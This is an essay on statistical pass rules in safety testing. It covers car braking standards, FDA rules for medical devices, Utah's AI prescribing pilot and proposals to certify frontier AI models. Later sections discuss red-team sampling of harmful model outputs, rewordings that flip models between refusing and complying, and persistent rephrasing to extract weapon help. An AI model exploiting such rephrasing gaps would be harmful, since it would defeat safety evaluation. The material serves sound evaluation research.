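Under the five-of-seven rule, a car passes with zero, one or two failures, so its chance of passing is (1 − p)⁷ + 7p(1 − p)⁶ + 21p²(1 − p)⁵. The table compares the proposals with the UN rule for a single scenario.

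| True failure rate | Five of seven | Three of five | First run, or three after a failure | UN rule, one scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99% | 99% |
| 10% | 97% | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| 20% | 85% | 94% | 90% | 90% |
| 30% | 65% | 84% | 80% | 78% |
| 50% | 23% | 50% | 56% | 50% |

All four rules would almost always pass a system that fails one run in ten. The five-of-seven rule rejects bad systems best because it uses more runs, but even it rules out only failure rates above about 66 per cent on a single scenario.

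A rule requiring five successes in seven runs of each scenario would take 70 runs for ten scenarios. Systems with failure rates of 5, 10 and 20 per cent would pass 96, 77 and 20 per cent of the time, compared with 88, 58 and 14 per cent under the UN rule. A pass would exclude failure rates above about 26 per cent, compared with 25 per cent under the UN rule. The UN rule therefore protects the public almost as well with only 20 to 22 runs. The roughly 50 extra runs mainly protect the manufacturer from having a fairly good system rejected.

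A rule that requires a pass on every run is much stricter. If NHTSA performed 20 runs, a system with a failure rate of 1 per cent would have an 82 per cent chance of passing them all, and a system with a failure rate of 5 per cent would have a 36 per cent chance. Over 100 runs, the first system's chance would fall to 37 per cent. The standard does not set the number of runs, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation complained that NHTSA could keep testing a car until it failed once and then declare it non-compliant. NHTSA replied that the tests are for hardware in as-new condition and that it would not use them to wear cars out. That answers the concern about worn tyres and brakes but not the statistical problem, since even a car that never wore out would eventually fail if its failure rate were above zero.

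FMVSS 127 therefore has no single operating characteristic curve and states no acceptable failure rate. Legally the acceptable rate is zero, but in practice it depends on how many runs NHTSA has the budget to conduct, so a manufacturer has to choose its own target. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing 20 runs, its system needs a failure rate of about 0.26 per cent or less. Showing that by testing alone, at 95 per cent confidence, would take about 1,170 runs without a failure. The strict rule lets the government test cheaply by leaving most of the statistical work to the manufacturer.

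### What repeats are for

The carmakers' best precedent was FMVSS No. 135, the standard for ordinary car brakes, which allows several attempts at some tests. The Alliance argued that automatic braking should get at least the same allowance, because it is also a form of braking and has the added variability of sensors and software.

NHTSA answered that the older standard allows repeats because a human driver presses the pedal. When it first proposed that standard in 1985, it said that test drivers normally needed three or four stops to get a car's best performance. It did not allow repeats in a test with hot brakes, because drivers could meet the requirement without them and the brakes had to stay at the right temperature. A later standard on stability control in heavy vehicles also allows several attempts, to make up for driver error. In the FMVSS 127 tests, by contrast, the car brakes by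 itself, and a robot presses the pedal in scenarios that include some manual braking.

This is a good answer to the argument from precedent. Repeats in a test with a human driver help show what the car can do, whereas a test of an automatic system should show what it will do without help. If one good stop out of six were enough, a system that failed half the time would pass 98 per cent of the time. That would be reasonable if the failures were the test driver's fault, but not if they were the car's. NHTSA conceded that the repeats in FMVSS 135 may also allow for other kinds of variation, though it called this a side effect.

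NHTSA's answer on the other kinds of variation is less complete. It pointed out that repeating a test does not remove fixed differences between tracks, or between a dummy and a real pedestrian. It added that the test procedure already controls much of the remaining variation by limiting temperature and weather, specifying the dummies and giving instructions for aiming the headlamps. But its own results still varied when the nominal speeds and gaps were the same. NHTSA expects manufacturers to allow for this by building in a margin, so that a car that brakes slightly late still stops in time. The extra distance can absorb variation in timing or friction, but it does not help if the software occasionally fails to recognise the target at all.

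### Whether any car could pass every run

The Alliance also argued that no rule should require what current cars cannot do. In NHTSA's research, at least one model hit the car ahead at least once in every scenario. At 64 km/h and above, fewer than half of the models avoided it on every run, and only two avoided contact at 72 km/h, the highest speed in that series. In the pedestrian tests, cars failed more than a quarter of the runs even at 16 km/h, and none passed every run at 65 km/h in the dark.

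NHTSA relied on the best-performing car and on evidence that cars were improving. That car, which cost less than the market average, avoided contact in all of the 2023 tests except three of the five runs behind a braking car. The agency also cited findings from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which tests cars for American insurers, that the share of models avoiding a stationary car at 70 km/h in every run rose from 10 per cent for the 2023 model year to 56 per cent for 2024. US law allows NHTSA to set standards that force manufacturers to develop new technology, so it did not need to show that most cars already complied.

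For this best performer, the definition of a failure mattered more than the number of permitted failures. It failed three of five runs, so it would have failed the industry's proposed three-of-five rule and could no longer have met the proposed five-of-seven rule. But it would have passed under the industry's separate request to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, because it hit the other car at only about 5 km/h or less.

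NHTSA also refused that request. It estimated that allowing low-speed contact with pedestrians would lead to an additional 2,192 minor injuries, 31 moderate injuries, three serious injuries and one death each year. It had weaker data for collisions between cars, but argued that small changes in risk add up over about 1.75 million rear-end crashes a year.

The carmakers replied that a stricter rule could make cars brake earlier and more often when there was no real danger. The Alliance's simulation of a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstruction gave the car 0.35 seconds to respond, less time than a human driver behind it would need to react. NHTSA accepted that false braking happens but said that nobody had produced data showing that the standard would increase it. FMVSS 127 has two tests for false braking, and NHTSA handles other cases through its power to investigate defects and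 order recalls. With any detector, a manufacturer can reduce missed targets by making the system quicker to brake, but this can also increase false braking. The standard tests precisely for missed targets, while its two track scenarios for false braking can reveal little about how often it happens over years of driving. How much the stricter rule would increase false braking is still unknown.

### The American standard in late 2026

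FMVSS 127 does not yet bind manufacturers. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, April 2026) reported that litigation, later regulatory action and a freeze by the Trump administration had left carmakers unsure when and in what form the rule would take effect. On 24 November, NHTSA proposed the two-year delay mentioned earlier, which would also move the deadline for small manufacturers from September 2030 to September 2032. The proposal would clarify the tolerances on test speeds and add a procedure to check that a car detects faults in its own braking system.

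NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, explained that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". His statement weakens the agency's 2024 argument that rapidly improving test results were a sign that carmakers could comply by 2029. It does not settle the dispute over repeats, because cars that often fail at high speed or in low light would also struggle under a five-of-seven rule. The agency has asked for comments and data on false braking and on whether the requirements are practicable, so carmakers can raise both issues again. Its announcement does not mention allowing failed runs. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reported that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a road safety group, called the delay unnecessary and said it would endanger road users.

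### A screen for designs

Neither rule measures a rare failure rate, and the UN rule was not designed to do so on its own. Under paragraph 6.10, the manufacturer must also provide documentation showing that the system can reliably deliver the required performance. The technical service must assess a file, described in an annex, that lists everything the system senses and controls, states the limits within which it works, and explains how it stays safe when a component fails. The manufacturer must keep its more detailed analysis open to inspection during approval and store it for ten years after production ends. Authorities normally inspect production every two years.

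The track tests check the claims in this file. If the manufacturer claims that the system handles a stationary car at 40 km/h and the car then fails both runs, the authority has learned from two runs that something is wrong with the claim. A single unexplained failure can lead to further tests even if the car stays within the cap. Investigating the cause of each failure makes sense with so few runs, because one failure in 21 is consistent with a failure rate anywhere from a fraction of 1 per cent to about 20 per cent.

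Regulators can also accept a weak bound because automatic braking is a back-up for a driver. If it fails to act, the driver may still brake, and the situation is roughly the same as in a car without the system. The same bound would be much harder to accept for driverless cars, where proposals often start from a target fatality rate instead.

Crash records suggest that random failures in the listed scenarios are only a small part of the problem. *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEBS2) reports to GRVA* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) summarises an analysis that the Finnish Crash Data Institute presented in April 2026, covering fatal crashes from 2018 to 2023 involving cars with automatic braking. The system began to brake in only two of the 75 crashes examined. In ten it lacked a relevant function, such as detecting crossing traffic, in six it was outside its working limits, and in eight the driver's actions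 prevented it from activating. In another 14, it could not detect an oncoming vehicle. The data leave out crashes that the system prevented or made survivable, so they do not give a failure rate, but they do show fatal situations that repeating the current scenarios would not have covered, however many times they were run.

The UN group now revising the regulation received the Finnish analysis at its first meeting and has until September 2028 to deliver a new text. It has to draft requirements for pedestrians at night and look into higher speeds, additional points of impact and ways to avoid false braking.

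## Confidence bounds in medical device approval

UN Regulation 152 limits the number of failed runs but leaves readers to work out what a pass proves. Some American rules for medical devices instead apply the requirement to the confidence bound, which states the acceptable failure rate in the text and means that a company with a small study needs better results than a company with a large one.

### Glucose sensors

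FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) contains the accuracy requirements for glucose sensors that send their readings to other devices, including insulin pumps that set the dose automatically. FDA first applied them to a Dexcom sensor in March 2018. Other companies can now sell similar sensors through the less demanding substantial equivalence process if they meet the same requirements.

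The company calculates the percentage of paired sensor and blood readings that agree within a stated margin, and the lower one-sided 95 per cent confidence bound on that percentage. In adults, the bound must exceed a floor for each of seven margins. The last column gives the fewest pairs that could meet each floor if every pair agreed and all were independent.

| Sensor reading | Margin | Floor for the lower bound | Fewest pairs |
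|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | 15 mg/dL | 85% | 19 |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | 15% | 70% | 9 |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 15% | 80% | 14 |
| Below 70 mg/dL | 40 mg/dL | 98% | 149 |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | 40% | 99% | 299 |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 40% | 99% | 299 |
| Whole range | 20% | 87% | 22 |

A reading below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) indicates low blood glucose, and one above 180 indicates high blood glucose. FDA sorts the pairs by the sensor's reading instead of the laboratory's, which makes sense because the wearer or the pump acts on that reading. FDA is much stricter about large errors than small ones. Between 70 and 180 mg/dL, almost 30 per cent of readings may be off by more than 15 per cent, but fewer than 1 per cent may be off by more than 40 per cent, an error that could lead to a dangerous dose of insulin.

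FDA does not set the number of volunteers or pairs, but the study must represent all intended users and the sensor's full measuring range. Using the bound means that a smaller study needs a higher rate of agreement. To meet the 87 per cent floor, a company needs agreement in 93 of 100 independent pairs, about 89 per cent of 1,000, or about 87.6 per cent of 10,000. Because a sensor has to meet every floor, one whose true performance falls below any of them has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing.

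Four further limits have no confidence bound, and two of them allow no exceptions. When the sensor reads below 70, the blood value may never be above 180, and when it reads above 180, the blood value may never be below 70. A larger study makes these two limits harder to meet. A sensor that makes such an error once in 10,000 relevant readings has a 90 per cent chance of making none in 1,000 of them, but only a 14 per cent chance of making none in 20,000. Carmakers had the same problem with NHTSA's requirement to pass every run.

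The other two limits concern the direction of change. At most 1 per cent of readings may show glucose rising when it is falling fast, and at most 1 per cent may show it falling when it is rising fast. Each of these limits applies to the observed percentage, so with 1,000 relevant readings, a sensor whose true error rate is exactly 1 per cent would meet it 58 per cent of the time.

### Readings from the same person

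These calculations treat every pair as independent, but each volunteer in a sensor study contributes many pairs. If a sensor sits badly in one person's skin, most of that person's readings may be wrong in the same direction. FDA's regulation does not prescribe a method for handling this correlation, so the company and FDA's reviewers have to agree on one.

One option is the correction that Kaur applied to groups of similar prompts. It uses the intraclass correlation, ρ (rho), which measures how alike results from the same person are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different people, and 1 if each person's results are all the same. If a study has N results in total, with m from each person, then:

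effective sample size = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The formula comes from the variance of a sum. If one result has variance σ², the sum of m independent results has variance mσ². If the results have pairwise correlation ρ, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different results adds ρσ², so the total is mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. The expression in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance. Dividing N by it gives the number of independent results that would be equally informative.

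Suppose 100 volunteers provide 200 pairs each and ρ is 0.1. The 20,000 pairs are worth about 957 independent ones. If 88 per cent of pairs agree within 20 per cent, a calculation that ignores clustering gives a lower bound of 87.6 per cent, and the sensor passes. Using the effective sample size lowers the bound to 86.3 per cent, and the sensor fails. Recruiting another 100 volunteers with 200 pairs each would double the effective sample size. Taking 1,000 pairs from each of the original volunteers would raise it only to 991, and no number of pairs from them could raise it above 1,000.

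### Needle shields

Some needles have a shield that covers the point after use, or a spring that retracts it, to protect staff from accidental needlesticks. FDA's *Medical Devices with Sharps Injury Prevention Features* (2005), a nonbinding guidance document, recommends testing these devices in simulated use. A health professional uses the device on a model of a patient, under conditions such as gloved hands or wet fingers. Each trial is one use of one device. A trial fails if there is a needlestick or a significant problem with the safety feature that may lead to an injury.

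The guidance includes a table of upper bounds on the true failure rate:

| Devices tested | No failures | One failure | Two failures | Three failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6% | 5.4% | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| 200 | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.9% |

These are the upper ends of two-sided 95 per cent intervals, so the confidence in each upper bound alone is 97.5 per cent, as FDA explains. At the one-sided 95 per cent level used elsewhere here, 500 devices without a failure give a bound of 0.6 per cent. (The 0.3 per cent for 1,000 devices looks like a slip, since the formula gives 0.37.)

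FDA considers testing 500 devices feasible for many products and expects a successful study of that size to have no failures. A device that fails 1 per cent of the time has less than a 1 per cent chance of passing. But a device that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 39 per cent chance of being rejected, and one that fails once in 200 uses has an 8 per cent chance of passing. A hospital that used 100,000 needles a year with a failure rate just under the bound could see almost 600 failures. FDA describes the test as a way to detect "grossly defective devices" and accepts that studies large enough to detect real differences in needlestick rates are generally not feasible.

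If a device fails and the company redesigns it, the FDA recommends repeating the whole study and reporting every failed test. Reviewers can then see how many attempts the company needed.

Each trial uses a new device, but each evaluator tests many devices. FDA suggests that each evaluator use about an eighth of the sample, or roughly 62 devices, to become familiar with the product. The bounds in its table assume that all 500 trials are independent. But if one evaluator's grip happens to suit the shield, all 62 of that person's trials may go well for the same reason. If the correlation between trials by the same evaluator were 0.05, the 500 trials would be worth about 123 independent ones, and a study without failures would rule out only failure rates above 2.4 per cent. The company would have to assume a value for the correlation, because it can't be estimated from a study without failures.

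### Defibrillators

An automated external defibrillator analyses a patient's heart rhythm and decides whether to advise or deliver an electric shock. A patient may die if the device misses a rhythm that needs a shock, and the device may cause a cardiac arrest if it shocks a heart that is still pumping. A rule for these devices therefore needs separate minimums for sensitivity, the share of shockable rhythms for which the device advises a shock, and specificity, the share of other rhythms for which it does not.

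FDA (2015) ordered manufacturers to file for full premarket approval for these devices. One such approval, for the Powerheart range, relied partly on goals that an American Heart Association task force had published in 1997. In each trial, the device makes one decision about one stretch of electrocardiogram (ECG), which reviewers classify separately. The table shows the goals and the results from real rescues, as reported in FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2018).

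| Rhythm and correct decision | Minimum sample | Goal | Goal for the 90% lower bound | Powerheart sample | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse ventricular fibrillation: shock | 200 | over 90% | over 87% | 1,035 | over 93% |
| Rapid ventricular tachycardia: shock | 50 | over 75% | over 67% | 58 | over 97% |
| Normal rhythm: no shock | 100 | over 99% | over 97% | 428 | 100% |
| Asystole (no electrical activity): no shock | 100 | over 95% | over 92% | 1,969 | over 99% |
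| Other non-shockable rhythms: no shock | 30 | over 95% | over 88% | 965 | over 96% |

Setting a separate minimum for each rhythm prevents good results on a common rhythm from hiding failures on a rare one. A device that never advised a shock would have been right on about three-quarters of the ECGs in the table, but it would have missed every one that required a shock.

This bound is less strict than the one in the glucose rule. It uses 90 per cent confidence, and its floor is below the performance goal, at roughly the lower bound a device would get if it just met the goal with the minimum sample. With 200 samples of coarse fibrillation, a device with a true sensitivity of 90 per cent would meet the goal about half the time, and one with a sensitivity of 87 per cent about one time in ten. For fine fibrillation, a weaker signal for which the right decision is less clear, the goals only require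 manufacturers to report the result. Powerheart devices advised a shock in 56 per cent of those cases.

The goals count ECG samples, and FDA's summary describes no correction for several samples coming from one patient. An earlier hospital study attached the device to 117 patients and recorded 1,163 decisions. The device detected all 92 shockable episodes, and the reported lower bound of 96.8 per cent matches the binomial formula for 92 independent trials. If those episodes had come from 23 patients with four each, and the correlation between episodes from the same patient were 0.5, they would be equivalent to about 37 independent trials and the bound would be 92 per cent.

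Failures can also cluster within patients. In *Automated external defibrillator*, a study of children in cardiac arrest, a device missed nine of 85 shockable rhythms, and the nine came from seven patients. The device detected 71 of 73 cases of ventricular fibrillation but only two of six cases of rapid tachycardia, a group far smaller than the minimum sample of 50.

The goals are also set for a clean signal. *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system* tested software that analyses the heart rhythm during chest compressions. Its specificity for asystole fell to 86.5 per cent, but the complete system, which also analyses the rhythm during a short pause in compressions, met the overall goals.

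The goals also do not cover how people use the device. Between January 2014 and August 2016, the Powerheart manufacturer received reports of 19 deaths in which something went wrong with a rescue. It attributed 11 to users who did not peel the pads properly from their backing, five to users who pressed the shock button too early, three to speakers damaged by mishandling, and none to the rhythm analysis. The company's usability studies, which address this kind of failure, had between 15 and 62 participants each.

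### Many answers to one prompt

Testers of language models face the same clustering problem when they draw several responses to each prompt, where a prompt corresponds to a patient and each response to a reading. Suppose a model answers harmfully 30 per cent of the time on one prompt in ten, and never on the others. Its overall failure rate, p, is 3 per cent. The correlation between responses to the same prompt is the variance of the failure rate between prompts divided by p(1 − p), or 0.0081 / 0.0291, which is about 0.28.

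A tester who draws ten responses to each of 100 prompts gets 1,000 responses that are worth about 285 independent ones. If none were harmful, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1 per cent, instead of the 0.3 per cent that 1,000 independent responses would give. A thousand responses to a single prompt would be worth fewer than four independent ones. If the tester chose that single prompt at random, the chance of seeing no failures would be 90 per cent, compared with only 5 per cent for trying 100 prompts once each.

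Repeated sampling is the right way to measure how often a model fails on a particular prompt. If a model gives a thousand harmless responses to one request for help with a weapon, its failure rate on that exact wording is probably below 0.3 per cent, but the responses are very weak evidence about other wordings. If the developer has set the software to always take the most probable token, and the output is in fact repeatable, the correlation between responses to the same prompt is 1 and the effective sample size is the number of prompts.

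### Generative AI in medical devices

FDA reviews devices that contain AI through the same routes as other devices, and can authorise some planned software changes in advance. In its coverage of a 2025 request for comments, Medical Device Network reported that companies test many of these devices mainly on past patient data or fixed benchmarks. FDA was concerned that such tests, though they can establish a baseline, are not designed to predict how a device will behave as clinical conditions change.

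Devices that use generative AI to produce text or other open-ended output are harder to fit into this system. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. FDA had published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the month before. FDA says on the paper's web page that it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy change. The paper therefore contains no pass rule that a company could use today.

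Digital Health Insights reported that FDA starts from the view that tests for software with limited inputs and fixed outputs may not suit generative AI. FDA is considering a two-part approach modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes both parts. Benchmarking would test clinical knowledge, analysis and safety on reusable sets of questions. Clinical confirmation would then check the device on real patients' data, with actors playing patients, in a trial, or by other methods. A device's risk would depend on how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that FDA could require more evidence for riskier devices, but that FDA's paper does not settle which generative AI functions count as medical devices.

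The FDA would evaluate the finished product for its intended use, not the general-purpose model inside it. A model's developer could file technical information for device companies to refer to, but Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that this would not authorise the model for any medical use. Each device company would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective. Limiting the evaluation to an intended use keeps the range of test cases manageable, since a company can at least describe the patients and questions its product is for.

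The paper leaves open the numbers that matter most for a pass rule. FDA asks 26 questions in it, including what outcomes to measure and how large the samples should be. Lenz objects that the paper also does not explain how a company should set acceptance criteria for a product that gives varying output and may keep changing. RAPS's *GenAI* reported that FDA had received more than 500 comments, and that their advice differed widely.

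FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. For example, it could approve a device after 300 independent cases without a failure, which rules out a failure rate of 1 per cent. It could then collect from actual use the 2,700 or so further cases needed to rule out a rate of 0.1 per cent. If the true rate were just under 1 per cent, about 27 of those patients would experience a failure. Lenz observes that FDA has suggested this kind of trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

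### Utah's acne-prescribing pilot

A state pilot in Utah already loosens supervision as cases accumulate. Since October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health has been able to issue new prescriptions for acne treatments. In *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Bruce (2026) reported three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and after that checks a weekly sample.

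The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes some state rules for 12 months. It is not device approval, and it expressly rules out any "endorsement or approval" of the technology. Federal law still applies, including any FDA requirements that cover the product. The company may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm caused by the AI's output.

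The two patient counts need a definition of failure and a limit on the number of failures before they can serve as a pass rule. Suppose a failure is any decision that a competent physician would have rejected, and that none occurs. After 100 patients, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is 3 per cent. After 500 it is 0.6 per cent, the same as for FDA's 500 needles. A system that made a bad decision for one patient in 100 would have a 37 per cent chance of no failures in 100 patients, but less than a 1 per cent chance of none in 500. If one patient in 10,000 had a severe reaction that a physician would have foreseen, there would be a 95 per cent chance that none of the first 500 patients had one.

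Different patients are closer to independent trials than repeated responses to one prompt, but these bounds still depend on the reviewing physicians noticing every bad decision and on the system staying the same. If the company changed the AI after the hundredth patient, only the remaining 400 would count directly towards the new version, and the bound would be 0.75 per cent. The average failure rate could also hide a weakness in a small group. If 25 of the 500 patients had another skin condition that looks like acne, finding no failures among them would rule out only failure rates above 11 per cent for that group.

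## Proposals to certify general AI systems

Frontier models don't have the single task and known group of patients that Nolla's prescribing system has, but several groups want an authority or an auditor to certify them. In 2023 the psychologist Gary Marcus asked Congress to create an "FDA-like regulatory regime" for AI. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether the comparison between AI and drugs holds.

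Others have proposed more detailed procedures. *Certified Safe* (2024) adapts the process by which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs. In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) propose basing certification on tests with random samples from a precisely defined use. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Natan Levy and Gadi Perl propose that an authority set a maximum failure rate and that the developer show the system stays below it. Brundage and colleagues propose independent audits of whole companies.

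| Proposal | Object of the test | Who decides | Condition for passing | Number given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | Models trained with more than a set amount of computation | A new federal regulator | The model meets every item on an agreed list | None |
| Nessler and colleagues | Random cases from a defined use | The body that assesses conformity | Performance exceeds a minimum, at a stated confidence | None; a risk analysis sets it for each use |
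| *Bounding the Black Box* | Randomly altered inputs within a fixed range | An authority sets the limit; the developer runs the test | The upper bound on the failure rate is within the limit | One in a billion, in an example |
| Brundage and colleagues | A company's AI systems, computing hardware and governance | Accredited private auditors | The company's claims hold up, and its practices meet its own policies, the law and industry standards | No failure rate; four levels of confidence |

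### Where the drug model fits badly

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a firm must test its product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. Firms run the tests the regulator wants because they cannot sell the product without them. Drug companies also earn more from new products than from old ones, so they have good reason to keep the trust of the agency that will judge their next product.

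Repeated-trial approval works for drugs because the regulator can identify the product, a particular molecule, and knows which companies are running trials on it. Doctors know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and how to measure it. The trials are large enough to estimate how often these harms occur.

An AI model is harder to define as a fixed product than a drug is, because a developer or customer can train it further or build it into new software. Either change can make it more dangerous. Regulators would have to decide when a modified model counts as a new product and whether test results for one version apply to another.

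A drug that never reaches the market mostly goes unused, but a thief could copy and use an unreleased AI model. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval before large training runs as well as before release.

It is also unclear what to test for. The economist Frank Knight described a kind of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. Carpenter and Ezell think that for frontier AI, even the list may have important gaps. They compare this to the failure of stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis to include a severe enough fall in house prices. A pass rule such as "no failures in 299 trials" needs a definition of failure, and an authority cannot write one for a harm nobody has thought of.

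Enforcement is difficult even for drugs. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. An authority might be able to detect large AI training runs because they use so much computing power, but it would have less control over developers abroad or small groups that modify an existing model.

Carpenter and Ezell think the two greatest obstacles to approval are the difficulty of enforcement and the lack of large samples and well-defined risks, but they do not conclude that approval is impossible. American drug law developed gradually. It began in 1906 with powers to inspect and remove products already on sale, and Congress did not require proof of effectiveness until 1962. Lighter rules for AI, such as compulsory reporting, could produce knowledge that a later approval system would need. But they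 concede that learning gradually is a poor strategy if an early failure could be catastrophic.

### Borrowing from aircraft certification

*Certified Safe* proposes that developers apply to the regulator for permission before starting a training run above the computation threshold. The application includes a description of the model, a prediction of how its capabilities will grow during training, and the developer's safety and security measures. If the regulator authorises the run, the developer tests the model at intervals and revises any predictions that prove wrong. The regulator can halt training in extreme cases, for example if the model already matches the best existing models a third of the way through and will probably improve much further.

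Training usually takes several months, and during that time the regulator and developer also agree on what the finished model must do. The regulator writes a list of requirements, called the certification basis, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. If the model meets them all, the regulator issues a document stating the conditions under which the developer may deploy it.

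Aviation requirements can be very precise. A two-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 per cent from 400 feet above the take-off surface, and its emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes. The FAA adds special conditions for unusual designs, including 32 for the Airbus A380. *Certified Safe* does not propose a comparable list for AI. One of its few examples is a "sufficiently low" rate of harmful answers on a test of social bias, but it does not specify a rate.

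The paper calls for requirements that are both specific and comprehensive, but acknowledges that a very specific list may miss important dangers and create "an illusion of safety assurance". It therefore suggests that early lists lean towards broad principles. However, a principle such as "the model must not help people to build weapons" does not set how many attempts testers should make or what result would fail the model, so an authority that followed this advice would begin without a pass rule.

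A long list of tests also makes a good model more likely to fail. If the model has a 99 per cent chance of passing each test, and the results are independent, it has a 61 per cent chance of passing all of 50 tests and a 13 per cent chance of passing all of 200. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing 50, it would need a 99.9 per cent chance on each. An aircraft maker can achieve this by building in a margin, such as a climb gradient of 2 per cent where the rule requires 1.2. The equivalent margin for a language model is a failure rate well below the limit, which takes many more trials to show.

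### Random samples from a defined use

Nessler and colleagues want a certifier to begin with a description of the intended use that is precise enough for an independent engineer to draw random cases from it. A risk analysis then sets the minimum performance. The certifier tests the system on newly drawn cases and checks whether it meets that minimum at a stated level of confidence. This procedure follows nearly the same logic as a glucose sensor study. It addresses two of the binomial formula's premises, that the trials resemble use and that they are independent.

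These proposals rule out a fixed test set. If a certifier used the same prompts every time, some would eventually end up in training data, and the results would no longer show how the model handles other prompts. The UN can publish its braking scenarios with less risk, because reliably stopping for a stationary vehicle at 40 km/h is itself useful on the road. For AI models, the certifier needs a fresh sample of prompts for each test and a new test after each update, since any change can improve some answers and make others worse.

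One of the three, Thomas Doms, works for TÜV Austria, an inspection company with its own AI audit catalogue and therefore a commercial interest in certification. Winter, Eder and colleagues described the first version of the catalogue in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021). It covered only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only for uses where errors do little harm. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) notes that the catalogue is not public, so other auditors cannot use it directly.

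Nessler and colleagues believe that a certifier could apply their method to a chat assistant's answers to typical first prompts. For example, it could draw opening prompts at random from a month of real conversations and count any unrequested harmful content as a failure. Finding no failures in 2,995 answers would rule out a failure rate of 0.1 per cent or higher at 95 per cent confidence. They suggest that the law could reasonably prohibit such output because a certifier can test for it.

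Such a certificate would be valid but narrow. If one opening prompt in 100,000 asks for help with a biological weapon, the sample has a 97 per cent chance of containing no such prompt. Nessler and colleagues allow the certifier to deliberately include more of them if the analysis corrects for it. Even then, the test would not cover a user who keeps rephrasing the request until the model complies. Nessler and colleagues say that a test on random prompts is "not predictive for adversarial robustness".

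European law already provides for type examination of some AI with a single function. From 20 January 2027, machinery makers will need a notified body to assess safety components that use machine learning. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is still no systematic method for this that notified bodies accept. It recommends a structured argument that divides the claim "this component is acceptably safe" into measurable claims, with evidence for each. The manufacturer would keep checking these claims after approval. For instance, if a system for detecting people missed someone in five successive images, that could mean one of the claims no longer held. The approach relies on understanding the component's task and surroundings, which is much harder for a general model.

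### The one-in-a-billion certificate

Levy and Perl cite research in which minor changes in syntax caused leading language models to switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time. A model that passes a benchmark in one wording may therefore fail it in another. They propose that, before the developer runs any tests, the authority publicly set the acceptable failure rate and the range of input variation the certificate covers. The company that wants to sell the product would then not be the one deciding how much risk is acceptable.

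The calculation uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. Levy and Perl illustrate them with a braking system that has to recognise pedestrians in camera images. RoMA takes an image that the system classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies, for example with added glare. For each copy, it records the system's confidence in the most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, RoMA can use their average and standard deviation to calculate how often a score would cross the failure threshold. gRoMA repeats this for many images, averages the results, and adds a margin in case the sampled images were unusually easy.

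RoMA can estimate failure rates far too low to observe because it assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. Suppose 1,000 altered copies have an average score of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and any score above 0.5 is a failure. The threshold is six standard deviations above the average, which a normal distribution exceeds about once in a billion draws. RoMA would give that as the failure rate even if none of the copies had failed. But 1,000 scores are too few to establish whether the distribution is still normal that far from the average. If one alteration in 10,000 causes a failure, the sample has about a 90 per cent chance of including no such alteration, and the true failure rate is 100,000 times the reported one.

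Levy and Perl report that when random typing errors alter a language model's input, the scores often fail a standard test for normality, even after a mathematical transformation intended to correct them. The formal guarantee, which assumes normality, then no longer applies. They point out that the estimates can still be accurate. In one case, RoMA estimated that a model would handle 94.44 per cent of altered inputs correctly, and an exhaustive count gave 94.61 per cent. However, this shows accuracy only for failure rates of around 5 per cent. An error of 0.17 percentage points is small at that level, but it is 1.7 million times as large as an acceptable failure rate of one in a billion.

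If the scores are not normally distributed, the developer can either count every possible alteration, which is feasible only for small sets of inputs, or choose a different kind of alteration. Levy and Perl suggest replacing words with others of similar meaning, since the scores are then usually normal. But with that change, the certificate would no longer cover typing errors, which users will make.

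The sample size is a bigger obstacle. gRoMA takes its margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to fall below the true average:

P(true average ≥ sample average + t) ≤ e^(−2nt²)

Here t is the margin. Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for n gives:

n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

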